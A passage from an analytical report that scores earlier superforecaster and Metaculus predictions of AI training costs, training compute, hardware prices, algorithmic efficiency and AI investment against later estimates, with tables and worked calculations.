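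Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the clearest evidence of when training cost passed the 2050 median forecast of $300 million. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, which comes to $490 million at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. A second calculation, based on chip depreciation and electricity, also gives $490 million. The choice of method therefore makes little difference, but both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which depends on vague public statements by xAI. At $2 an hour, the cost would be below $300 million only if training took fewer than 150 million H100-hours, about 40% less than the estimate.

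| Superforecaster or expert median | Passed at rental prices | Passed by amortised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2030: $100–180 million | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | GPT-4.5, trained by about September 2024 |
| 2050: about $300 million | probably GPT-4.5, trained by about September 2024 | Grok 4, July 2025 |

The entry for GPT-4.5 in the last row is only probable. If the errors in the three inputs to its cost estimate are independent, there is about a 70% chance that its rental cost was above $300 million. Either way, training cost passed the superforecasters' median for 2050 less than three years after forecasting closed.

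Allowing for inflation makes the forecast look worse. If participants meant 2050 dollars, and prices rise by 2.5% a year, their $300 million would be worth about $150 million in 2022 dollars. Gemini Ultra's rental cost had passed that figure by the end of 2023.

Public evidence for 2026 is much thinner. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database by amortised cost in 2023 dollars. As of July 2026, the record was roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, or about $400 million. Grok 4's cost in 2023 dollars would be somewhat higher but still roughly tenfold, so the database may contain no later estimate above Grok 4's. If so, the reason is probably missing data, since the database has cost estimates for only some models.

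Company accounts suggest that the true record is now considerably higher. Epoch AI found that Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of this may not be for training. GPT-4.5's final run took about 6% of OpenAI's estimated $6.8 billion of computing costs in 2024. The same share of $40 billion would be about $2.3 billion, twice the top of the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2050. This estimate applies one company's share to another company's budget, and the share may well have changed, so it can't establish whether any run has cost more than $1 billion. But a $1 billion run would take only 2.5% of a year's computing spending at Anthropic's current rate.

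### Forecast and actual growth

The participants did expect fast growth in the short run. In their written arguments, some put the cost of the largest recent runs at around $10 million. To reach the forecast $35 million by the end of 2024, spending would have had to grow by a factor of 3.5 in a little over two years, or about 1.8 a year.

The low starting point caused most of the 2024 error. GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before forecasting closed, cost $79 million at rental prices. Growth of 3.5 times from there would have given about $275 million, within a factor of 1.4 of GPT-4.5's estimated $390 million. The starting figure was too low by a factor of about 8, which multiplied by the remaining 1.4 gives the full factor of 11.

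After 2024, the larger problem is the growth rate the superforecasters expected. If their median for 2030 was $100 million, they expected spending to grow by about 19% a year from 2024 to 2030 and by less than 6% a year from then until 2050. If it was $180 million, the rates were 31% and 3%. Either way, the average from 2024 to 2050 is 8.6% a year.

| Source of the rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|
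| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | 8.6% (6.4–11%) |
| Experts, 2024–2050 | 5.7–19.5% |
| Trend in amortised cost, 2016–2023 | 140% (100–190%) |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4, rental cost, 2023–2025 | about 120% |
| GPT-4 to Grok 4, amortised cost, 2023–2025 | about 190% |

The trend in the third row comes from Cottier and colleagues, who fitted a line to 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute at release. Cost grew 2.4 times a year, doubling about every nine months. At the superforecasters' average rate, it would double every 101 months. The estimate of the trend is fairly robust. Using rental prices changes it only to 2.5 times a year, and leaving out models trained on Google's chips, whose costs are the least certain, raises it to about 3. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Fortune (2024) that costs were roughly tripling each year, with compute requirements growing fourfold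 and efficiency by a factor of 1.3.

The growth rate since GPT-4 depends more on which training runs are compared. It is only about 80% a year up to Grok 4 if measured from Gemini Ultra's rental cost instead. Poleg's chart shows tenfold growth between March 2023 and July 2026, which is equivalent to doubling every year. All of these rates are at least four times the top of the experts' range.

For a model of AI timelines released in May 2023, Epoch AI's researchers assumed that spending would grow by between 34% and 91% a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Spending from GPT-4 to Grok 4 grew faster than that, but even the bottom of their range was well above both the superforecasters' and the experts' intervals.

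Cottier and colleagues calculated that if the 2016–2023 trend continued, the most expensive announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The same trend gives about $37 billion by the end of 2030, which would make the 2030 medians too low by a factor of 200 to 370 (2.3 to 2.6 orders of magnitude). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also concludes that the largest models of 2030 will need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends hold. The two projections are compatible because the second is for total investment rather than the cost of a single run, and buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as using it for the training run.

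The trend may not last until 2030, because electricity, chips or investors' patience could run out first. The size of the 2030 error depends heavily on whether the trend continues. If spending on a single run never rose above Grok 4's $490 million, the 2030 medians would be too low by a factor of only 2.7 to 4.9.

The growth forecasts for 2024 to 2050 could still turn out right in principle, because a long stagnation might follow the current boom. Starting from GPT-4.5's $390 million, average growth of 8.6% a year would put the most expensive training run at about $3.3 billion in 2050. On the recent trend, developers would reach that level in 2027, and spending would then have to stay there for more than two decades for the forecast to be right. Growth of 19.5% a year, the top of the experts' range, would lead to about $40 billion in 2050. Developers would reach that level around 2030 on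 the recent trend, so that forecast could still be right if spending stopped growing at about that point.

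## Scoring the forecasts of training compute, hardware prices and efficiency

The XPT had no question about training compute, but the superforecasters' answers on spending and chip prices together imply that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest run developers had announced by then used roughly twice as much, and the largest they had probably completed used about 11 times as much. Metaculus asked about training compute directly, and its two groups' median forecasts for 2025 were too low by factors of about 8 and 17.

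The other two XPT forecasts are harder to score. The superforecasters expected computing to cost more at the end of 2024 than it probably did in 2023, and their forecast of training efficiency may never have an official outcome.

### The largest training runs

| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Minerva (Google) | June 2022 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
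| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | about 5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | more than 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | about 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 |

OpenAI and Meta published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The figure for GPT-4.5 is a chip-time calculation that uses the same central estimates as its cost, 63,000 H100 chips for 122 days (184 million chip-hours), and assumes 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

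(1.84 × 10^8 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The true figure has about an 80% chance of being between 1.4 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^26, assuming independent errors in the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation. The remaining figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

The same calculation for Grok 4, using its estimated 246 million H100-hours and assuming 40% utilisation, gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 30% below Epoch AI's figure. Higher utilisation or some use of 8-bit arithmetic could explain the difference.

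Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The table is consistent with this estimate, since compute increased roughly 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in just over five years, an average factor of 4.2 a year.

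Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the trend had continued, the record would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Developers had enough hardware for a run that size. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Its owner may well use it for several jobs at once, so this shows only that such a run was possible. Still, a lack of disclosure explains the unbroken record at least as well as a slowdown does.

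Epoch AI's search would also miss a large model if its developer never let outsiders test it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* describes a search for models that scored at least as well on tests as the weakest of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection AI's Inflection-2. Epoch AI also checked Chinese leaderboards, and then estimated the compute of each candidate.

### The XPT's implied forecast of compute

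Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median answer on chip prices for 2024 into 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Multiplying this by their median forecast of spending gives:

$35 million × (7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This number is an inference, and possibly no participant would have given it. The 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered one question may not have been the same people who answered the other, and the product of two medians needn't equal the median of individuals' own products.

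The larger problem is that the two answers use different kinds of price. Question 46 is about the money spent on a training run, while question 47 is about the retail price of a chip's theoretical speed. Developers pay less than retail for large orders, which makes the compute inferred from the two answers too low. They also pay for servers, networking and electricity, and get only 30–50% of the theoretical speed, which has the opposite effect.

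These errors roughly cancelled out. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a dollar bought 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP at $2.12 an hour, the central rental price for GPT-4.5. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dollar bought 6.1 × 10^17 FLOP at $2 an hour, or about 8.4 × 10^17 by amortised cost. The superforecasters' figure of 7 × 10^17 was close to what developers got for a dollar of training in 2024, although participants were answering a different question. Almost all of the error in the implied compute forecast therefore comes from the spending forecast.

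| Largest run by the end of 2024 | Actual compute (FLOP) | Implied forecast (2.5 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Best documented: Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | too low by 1.6 times (0.19 orders of magnitude) |
| Largest announced: Gemini Ultra | about 5 × 10^25 | too low by 2.0 times (0.31) |
| Largest probably completed: GPT-4.5 | about 2.6 × 10^26 | too low by 11 times (1.03) |

The last two rows differ mostly because of timing. The forecast would have looked fairly good if scored from public information on 31 December 2024. It looked much worse two months later, after xAI and OpenAI had released models trained largely or entirely in 2024.

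An interval for the implied forecast depends on how errors in spending and price are related. The superforecasters' 90% interval for price ran from 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Combining the low ends of the price and spending intervals, and then the high ends, gives 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is wider than a true 90% interval unless the two errors always go in the same direction. If they are independent, the interval is about 6 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Gemini Ultra is inside both ranges and GPT-4.5 is outside both, so whether the interval contained the outcome remains unresolved, as it did for cost.

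The growth rate is a clearer miss. Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, which means that a dollar would buy about 18% more each year. Together with spending growth of 8.6% a year, this implies that training compute would grow by 29% a year, compared with 400% on Epoch AI's trend. By 2050 the largest run would use:

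$300 million × (7 × 10^17) × 2^(26 ÷ 4.1) ≈ 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP

This is 34 times as much as Grok 4 used. If training compute grows fivefold a year from July 2025, developers would reach it in the autumn of 2027, and if it grows fourfold a year, around the start of 2028. The implied forecast for 2030 is already too low. If the expected fall in prices was steady and the superforecasters' median for spending was $100 million, the largest training run of 2030 would use 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, well under half of Grok 4's total.

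### Direct forecasts on Metaculus

In the Our World in Data tournament, forecasters predicted the "highest estimated computation (in FLOPs) used in large AI training runs" by 2023, 2025 and three later years. According to Metaculus, at least ten Pro Forecasters answered every question, and an average of 19 forecasters answered each public question.

A secondary tabulation of the tournament's results gives the Pros' median forecasts as 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP for 2023 and 2.9 × 10^25 for 2025, and the public tournament's as 1.3 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25. The Pros' medians imply that compute doubles every 11 months, and the public's every 10. According to Metaculus' own summary, forecasters expected compute to double about every ten months, so the tabulated values look right.

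| Deadline | Largest known run | Pros | Public tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | too low by 7.7 times (0.89) | too low by 3.8 times (0.59) |
| 2025 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | too low by 17 times (1.24) | too low by 7.6 times (0.88) |

The errors for 2025 would fall to factors of 12 and 5.3 if Grok 4 used only the 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of the chip-time estimate. They would grow if someone had completed a larger run in secret, which was technically possible. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete that many runs in a month. Twenty such runs total about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a three-month run on the whole site could have used more than twice as much compute as Grok 4.

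These errors can also be expressed as delays. If a quantity grows fivefold each year, a forecast that is 17 times too low gives the value from about 21 months earlier, and one that is 7.6 times too low gives the value from about 15 months earlier. Google passed the Pros' median forecast for 2025 with Gemini Ultra, two years before the deadline.

Most of the Pros' error for 2025 was already in their forecast for 2023. That forecast was 7.7 times too low, and their growth rate from 2023 to 2025 made the error only 2.2 times larger. The 2023 forecast was probably too low because of the model they started from. According to Metaculus' summary, forecasters compared future training runs with Minerva and thought it likely, but not certain, that someone would soon release a larger model. They knew that GPT-4 was coming, but not that OpenAI had already trained it with about eight times as much compute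 as Minerva.

The Pros' median for 2023 was 2.4 times Minerva's compute. Multiplying GPT-4's roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2.4 gives 5 × 10^25, Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra. A match this exact is partly luck, because the estimate for GPT-4 is so uncertain, but the Pros seem to have judged the next year's growth well and applied it to an outdated starting point. Their forecast for growth after 2023 was too slow. They expected compute to double every ten months, which is 2.3 times a year and less than half the actual rate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a faster doubling time of six months.

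The two tournaments produced similar numbers for 2024. Geometric interpolation between the Metaculus medians for 2023 and 2025 gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the Pros and 2.9 × 10^25 for the public. The XPT's implied 2.5 × 10^25 lies between them. Asking about compute directly therefore didn't produce a noticeably better near-term forecast. The groups differed much more about growth after that. Metaculus forecasters expected compute to more than double each year for at least the next few years, while the XPT answers imply average growth of 29% a year up to 2050.

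Metaculus' separate question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, offers a longer record. It covers several dates, at least three of which have resolved. The largest models known at different times indicate roughly when they resolved. The resolutions in FLOP are as follows.

| Resolution (petaFLOPS-days) | In FLOP | Probable period |
|---|---|---|
| 13,500 | 1.2 × 10^24 | October 2021 to April 2022 |
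| 31,700 | 2.7 × 10^24 | June 2022 to mid-2023 |
| 321,000 | 2.8 × 10^25 | March 2023 to July 2024 |

The first value fits Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in October 2021. Google's PaLM surpassed that model's training compute in April 2022. The second value is Minerva's compute. The third is close to estimates for GPT-4 and lower than the figure Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The record rose about tenfold between the second and third resolutions.

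For one of these dates, the community's median was 16,980 petaFLOPS-days, and the middle half of its forecast ran from 7,718 to 37,330. Metaculus lists the result as 13,500 on one version of the page and 321,000 on another. The lower result is almost certainly the right one, because the forecast received a positive accuracy score, which would be very unlikely if the result were more than eight times the top of that range. If so, the median was 26% too high. Forecasters slightly overestimated compute in this case, over a short period and with a well-known record to start from, so they don't always underestimate it.

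The question for another date in the series is still open. The community's median forecast is 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 12 times Grok 4's compute. The middle half of the forecast runs from 6 × 10^26 to nearly 10^29 FLOP, a factor of more than 150. These forecasters are far less certain than XPT participants were about 2024 spending, for which the participants' 90% interval covered a factor of seven.

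### The price of computing

For question 47, participants forecast the lowest price of one GFLOPS on a widely used processor. Hadshar reported in 2023, about a year and a half before the deadline, that Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Later price rises could not have brought the outcome back inside the interval, because the question concerns the lowest price reached by each date.

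The size of the error depends on what the forecast is compared with. Ajeya Cotra had forecast 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar for 2025, while the XPT superforecasters' median was 7 × 10^17. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that Cotra's forecast would necessarily prove more accurate. For that to be certain, Epoch AI's estimate must already have passed the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is about 1.6 × 10^18 on a logarithmic scale. The superforecasters' median was therefore too low by a factor of at least 2.3 (0.37 orders of magnitude).

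The retail-price wording could explain part of this gap. Cotra's forecast allowed for the discounts that big companies get, whereas the XPT's did not. Hadshar thought this would explain most of the difference between the two forecasts. But Cotra's figure is 5.4 times the XPT's, so a discount that cut prices to a half or a third would still leave it 1.8 to 2.7 times as high.

A consumer graphics card allows a check at retail prices. NVIDIA launched the RTX 4090 in October 2022, before XPT forecasting closed, at $1,599 for about 82,600 GFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. That is 1.9 cents per GFLOPS, or about 1.8 cents in 2021 dollars. Converting the XPT forecast back into a price requires an assumption about how long a chip runs:

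| Assumed life of the chip | Median forecast for 2024 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 cents per GFLOPS | 2.1–8.8 cents |
| 3 years | 13.5 cents per GFLOPS | 6.3–26 cents |

On either assumption, the card was already cheaper than every value in the interval. It would fall within the interval only if the original conversion assumed a hardware life of less than about ten months. The retail wording is therefore probably not the main cause of the miss.

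There is a simpler explanation in the written arguments that Hadshar collected. Many participants took their starting price from an out-of-date Wikipedia article that the question's description had pointed them to. One team concluded that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data and had predicted future prices worse than those already available. It thought this fully explained why forecasts for 2024 differed so widely, even though the question should have required only a short extrapolation. Another team said its own forecast was based on few people, limited arguments and mistaken inputs.

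Outdated data explains the 2024 error but not the slow decline that superforecasters expected afterwards. Some participants argued that progress had slowed since 2010, that chips were approaching physical limits, or that a war over Taiwan could raise prices. Others thought that new technology such as optical computing might make prices fall suddenly.

| Source of the rate | Time for the price of computing to halve |
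|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024–2050 | 4.1 years (2.6–7.5) |
| Trend cited by one XPT team, tenfold each decade | 3.0 years |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2021 | about 2.5 years |
| AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 years |
| Lowest recorded prices up to 2017 | about 1.5 years |

The third row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which covered 470 chips. The last comes from AI Impacts, a research project that inferred a roughly tenfold fall every five years from a list of record low prices. All three measured trends, listed in the rows below the forecasts, are faster than the fast end of the superforecasters' interval.

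However, these trends measure different things. Epoch AI's figure for recent AI chips tracks how much performance an average dollar of spending bought, adjusted for inflation. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In mid-2024, the growth forecast would have looked too optimistic. A few years of fast improvement also don't show that a forecast for 2050 is wrong. If prices fell at the recent rate in 2025 and 2026, halving every 4.6 years after that would be enough to reach the superforecasters' median in 2050.

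Forecasts of hardware prices have not all missed in the same direction. In Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*, forecasters predicted how many points per dollar the best cards would score on a graphics test. Their median was 68, and they gave a 2% chance to a result below 40. The result was below 40, so computing was much more expensive than they had expected.

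Question 47 may be difficult to score officially, because the answer depends heavily on the choice of chip and number format. An H100 is about 15 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic on its specialised circuits than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so its price per GFLOPS varies by the same factor. Metaculus resolved a similar question, *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018), as "Ambiguous".

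### Training efficiency on ImageNet

Question 48 extends a measurement that OpenAI published in 2020. Its researchers took six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and recorded the compute it used. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* summarised this as the required compute halving every 16 months. It noted that Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips, would have made the same training only 11 times cheaper over the period.

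The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2030 imply a halving every 1.6 years (19 months), with an interval of 1.5 to 3.4 years. They expected only a slight slowdown from the trend OpenAI had published, whereas they expected growth in spending to fall to a small fraction of its recent rate. They were more optimistic about efficiency than Cotra, who had assumed halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, though her figures were for AI in general rather than a single well-defined task.

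Later research found faster progress. Epoch AI estimated in December 2022, after the XPT had closed, that better methods halve the compute needed for image classification every nine months. Its later estimate for language models was about eight months. Over the six years from 2024 to 2030, the three rates lead to very different totals:

| Rate | Halving time | Improvement over six years |
|---|---|---|
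| Superforecasters, ImageNet | 19 months | about 13 times |
| Epoch AI, image classification | 9 months | about 260 times |
| Epoch AI, language models | 8 months | about 510 times |

If progress on images continues at Epoch AI's central rate, the superforecasters' forecast of improvement between 2024 and 2030 will be too low by a factor of about 19. But the evidence for that rate is weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the superforecasters' 19 months. The interval for language models, about 5 to 14 months, does not include 19 months, but the question was not about language models.

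*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* presents the disagreement more starkly. It compares yearly growth in orders of magnitude and finds no overlap between Epoch AI's 80% interval and either XPT group's 90% interval. But its tables give Epoch AI's interval as 0.35–0.75 in one place and 0.21–0.65 in another. The superforecasters' interval of 0.09–0.2 is below both, while the experts' interval of 0.15–0.23 slightly overlaps the second.

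The contribution of better methods to progress in language models is also disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts designs with a two- to threefold efficiency gain, and five other well-known improvements with less than 1.5 times altogether. The combined gain is at most 4.5 times, which would take about a year and a half if the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. The list leaves out other sources of efficiency, such as better training data, so it doesn't disprove the eight-month estimate, but it is a reason not to treat that estimate as settled enough to mark a forecast wrong.

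The official outcome is a separate problem, because the last entry on OpenAI's public leaderboard for more efficient systems dates from May 2019. That entry recorded a 44-fold gain in efficiency. One XPT team found that researchers had not submitted anything to the leaderboard. They had little reason to, since by 2022 few people cared how efficiently they could match an image classifier from 2012.

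That leaves several possible answers for the end of 2024. A literal reading of the leaderboard would still give 44. Extending OpenAI's 16-month trend from May 2019 gives about 800, and Epoch AI's nine-month rate gives about 7,700. The highest is roughly 170 times the lowest, so a forecast's score would depend far more on the choice of source than on the quality of the forecast. The starting date can also change the answer. One XPT team got 382 for 2024 by applying OpenAI's growth rate from 2020, although the figure of 44 was already more than half a year old by then.

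A panel could settle the question by training recent systems to AlexNet's accuracy and measuring the compute, as OpenAI did. The experiment would cost little by current standards, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not include an outcome for question 48 in its summary of the first resolved questions. The superforecasters probably expected too slow a rate of improvement, but nobody has measured the size of the error on the task they were asked about.

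## Scoring forecasts of AI investment

Metaculus forecasters predicted total investment in AI companies much more accurately than they predicted training compute. For 2025, the Pros' median was too low by a factor of 1.4 (compared with 17 for compute), and the public tournament's median was within about 1% of the actual figure.

Part of this success was luck. The Pros' forecast for 2025 was too low if investment means all deals involving AI companies, but too high if it means only private funding.

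### The XPT's nearest questions

The XPT had no question about total investment in AI. The closest questions were on US spending on computer research and development and on the percentage of US GDP from software and information services. The Forecasting Research Institute lists both among the questions with outcomes in 2030, so neither can be scored yet.

Both are loose measures of AI investment. Computer research includes much work unrelated to AI. The GDP share depends on what software and information companies produce, so a company's purchase of AI chips doesn't raise it directly. Even a very large AI boom could also leave the share close to its earlier trend, because one percentage point of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, more than all the private investment that US AI companies received in 2025 ($286 billion).

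### What counts as investment

The direct forecasts come from Metaculus' *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022), which opened on 12 October 2022 and had 74 forecasters. The secondary tabulation that gives the compute forecasts also lists this question's medians, which were $195 billion for 2023 and $340 billion for 2025 among the Pros, and $282 billion and $489 billion in the public tournament.

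The outcomes come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest yearly review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report uses deal data from the company Quid and gives two main totals. Private investment is money, such as venture capital, that goes to AI companies with more than $1.5 million in funding. Total corporate investment also includes mergers and acquisitions, public share offerings, and minority stakes (purchases of less than half of a company).

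Neither total includes what large technology companies spend on their own data centres. That is capital spending, which is a third possible meaning of AI investment. Some events of 2025 show how the three differ:

| Event in 2025 | Private investment | Total corporate investment | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI raises $40 billion from investors | yes | yes | no |
| IBM buys the startup Seek AI | no | yes | no |
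| CoreWeave, a data-centre company, raises $1.5 billion by listing its shares | no | yes | no |
| Google commits $40 billion to data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas | no | no | yes, as it spends the money |

The question almost certainly meant total corporate investment. In its report on the tournament, Metaculus said the forecasts were about "global corporate investment in AI companies". Three months after the question opened, another forecasting site used nearly the same words for the same series. Good Judgment Open's *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023) gave "total annual investment in AI companies in the world" as $176.47 billion for 2021, citing the corporate total in that year's AI Index.

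The forecasts fit this reading. If the Pros started from $176 billion, their median for 2023 implied growth of about 10% over two years, which is plausible for a group that Metaculus described as divided between optimism and worry about the economy. Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* (2022) reported private investment of only $93.5 billion for 2021. If the Pros had started from that figure, they would have expected investment to more than double in two years.

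The tournament's usual rule was to take the first credible figure that Our World in Data reported for each year and ignore later revisions. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) converts the AI Index figures into 2021 dollars using US consumer prices. It covers deals involving privately held AI companies and leaves out public funding, publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure.

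Omitting public funding makes little difference to the score. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is about $8 billion a year, or 4% of total corporate investment in 2023.

### The investment figures

The next table gives the amounts in billions of dollars at each year's prices. The first four rows come from the 2026 AI Index. The last row gives the approximate total that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta reported paying for property and equipment, with Microsoft's quarters regrouped into calendar years.

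| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total corporate investment | 360.7 | 253.3 | 201.0 | 253.0 | 581.7 |
| of which private investment | 145.4 | 113.0 | 104.3 | 151.5 | 344.7 |
| of which mergers and acquisitions | 175.4 | 121.4 | 82.3 | 92.2 | 214.4 |
| of which minority stakes and public offerings | 40.0 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 22.6 |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 130 | 150 | 150 | 230 | 375 |

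US consumer prices rose by about 12% from 2021 to 2023 and by about 19% from 2021 to 2025. Total corporate investment for 2025 in the question's units is therefore:

$581.7 billion ÷ 1.19 ≈ $490 billion in 2021 dollars

Our World in Data added the 2025 figures in April 2026, so this should be very close to the value that settles the question.

The rule requires the first published figure for 2023, so the 2026 edition is the wrong source. In October 2025, Metaculus showed $168.2 billion for that year beside a related question by will_aldred and elifland (2023), *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI*. This is probably the resolved value, since 2023 was long over. At 2023 prices it is about $189 billion, close to the $201 billion that Stanford HAI now gives for total corporate investment and far above the $104 billion for private investment. This is further evidence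 that the question used the series for total corporate investment.

### The score under three definitions

All amounts in the next table are in 2021 dollars, and the errors in brackets are in orders of magnitude.

| Year and definition | Actual | Pros | Public tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, private investment | $93 billion | too high by 2.1 times (0.32) | too high by 3.0 times (0.48) |
| 2023, total corporate investment | $168 billion | too high by 1.2 times (0.06) | too high by 1.7 times (0.22) |
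| 2023, capital spending | about $130 billion | too high by 1.5 times (0.17) | too high by 2.2 times (0.33) |
| 2025, private investment | $290 billion | too high by 1.2 times (0.07) | too high by 1.7 times (0.23) |
| 2025, total corporate investment | $490 billion | too low by 1.4 times (0.16) | correct |
| 2025, capital spending | about $315 billion | too high by 1.1 times (0.03) | too high by 1.5 times (0.19) |

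The Pros' forecast of $340 billion for 2025 was higher than the private total and lower than the corporate total. The public tournament's forecast was either correct or substantially too high, depending on the total used. Both forecasts would look worse if only generative AI companies counted, meaning those whose systems produce text, images or other content. Private investment in these companies in 2025 was $171 billion, or about $144 billion in 2021 dollars, which would make the Pros' forecast too high by a factor of 2.4.

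The broadest definition would add capital spending to total corporate investment, which gives about $805 billion in 2021 dollars for 2025. The Pros' forecast would then be too low by a factor of 2.4 and the public's by a factor of 1.6. This sum counts some money twice, because a startup can raise a billion dollars and pay it to a cloud company, which then spends it on chips. Even with this double counting, the errors are far smaller than those for training compute.

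On the definition that the question used, neither group was better in both years. The Pros were closer for 2023 and the public for 2025. The public's accuracy for 2025 came from two errors that cancelled out. Its forecast for 2023 was 68% too high, and from there it expected growth of 32% a year. Investment actually grew by 71% a year from the lower starting point of $168 billion:

- forecast: $282 billion × 1.32² ≈ $490 billion
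- outcome: $168 billion × 1.71² ≈ $490 billion

The Pros expected the same 32% a year. They started from a more accurate figure for 2023, so nothing offset their low growth rate.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open were more sceptical about 2023. Their final forecast gave a 24% chance that the corporate total would reach $300 billion at that year's prices, and it did not. The Metaculus public median of $282 billion in 2021 dollars is about $317 billion at 2023 prices, which implies a more than 50% chance of reaching $300 billion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the 81 people on Good Judgment Open could update their forecasts until the end of 2023.

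Forecasts made with more information were not always more accurate. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for 2025 was $634 billion, which was 29% too high and less accurate than the public tournament's much earlier forecast. Forecasters by then knew about some very large deals, including OpenAI's $40 billion round in March and Anthropic's $13 billion round in September, but the total also depends on thousands of smaller ones. Stanford HAI counted 5,505 private funding events that year, of which 28 were above $1 billion.

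On the same date, the forecast for 2032 was $1.94 trillion. Investment would have to grow by about 22% a year from $490 billion in 2025 to reach that amount.

### Revisions to the data

The AI Index later made large upward revisions to the investment figures that forecasters started from in 2022. It first gave total corporate investment in 2021 as $176 billion, but its 2026 edition gives $361 billion. Its figure for private investment in 2021 rose from $93.5 billion to $145.4 billion. Late reports of deals and a broader definition of an "AI company" could each explain part of the increase. Metaculus forecasters had listed changes in that definition among the factors that might affect the 2025 figure.

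The revisions change the investment figures that the forecasts should be compared with. In the first published figures, investment fell by 5% after inflation between 2021 and 2023, from $176 billion to $168 billion. In the 2026 edition, it fell by half over the same period, from $361 billion to $179 billion in 2021 dollars.

They also change the verdict on growth to 2025. The Pros' median was 1.9 times the 2021 figure that forecasters had in front of them, and the public's was 2.8 times. Within the 2026 edition, investment in 2025 was only 1.36 times its 2021 level after inflation. If the original $176 billion had grown at that rate, the result would have been:

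$176 billion × 1.36 ≈ $240 billion

Against that figure, the Pros' forecast would be too high by a factor of 1.4 and the public's by a factor of 2. Under the official rule, the Pros' forecast is too low by a factor of about 1.4.

This comparison probably understates growth, because later editions may raise the 2025 figure as they raised the one for 2021. The size of any increase is hard to predict. The estimate of total corporate investment in 2023 has risen by only about 6% since it was first published, from roughly $189 billion to $201 billion.

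The official score should still use the first published figures, because participants agreed to that rule. But a forecast can match the first figure for 2025 partly because the database grew, so the public tournament's near-exact result is weak evidence that its members foresaw how fast investment would grow.

### Why investment fell while training costs rose

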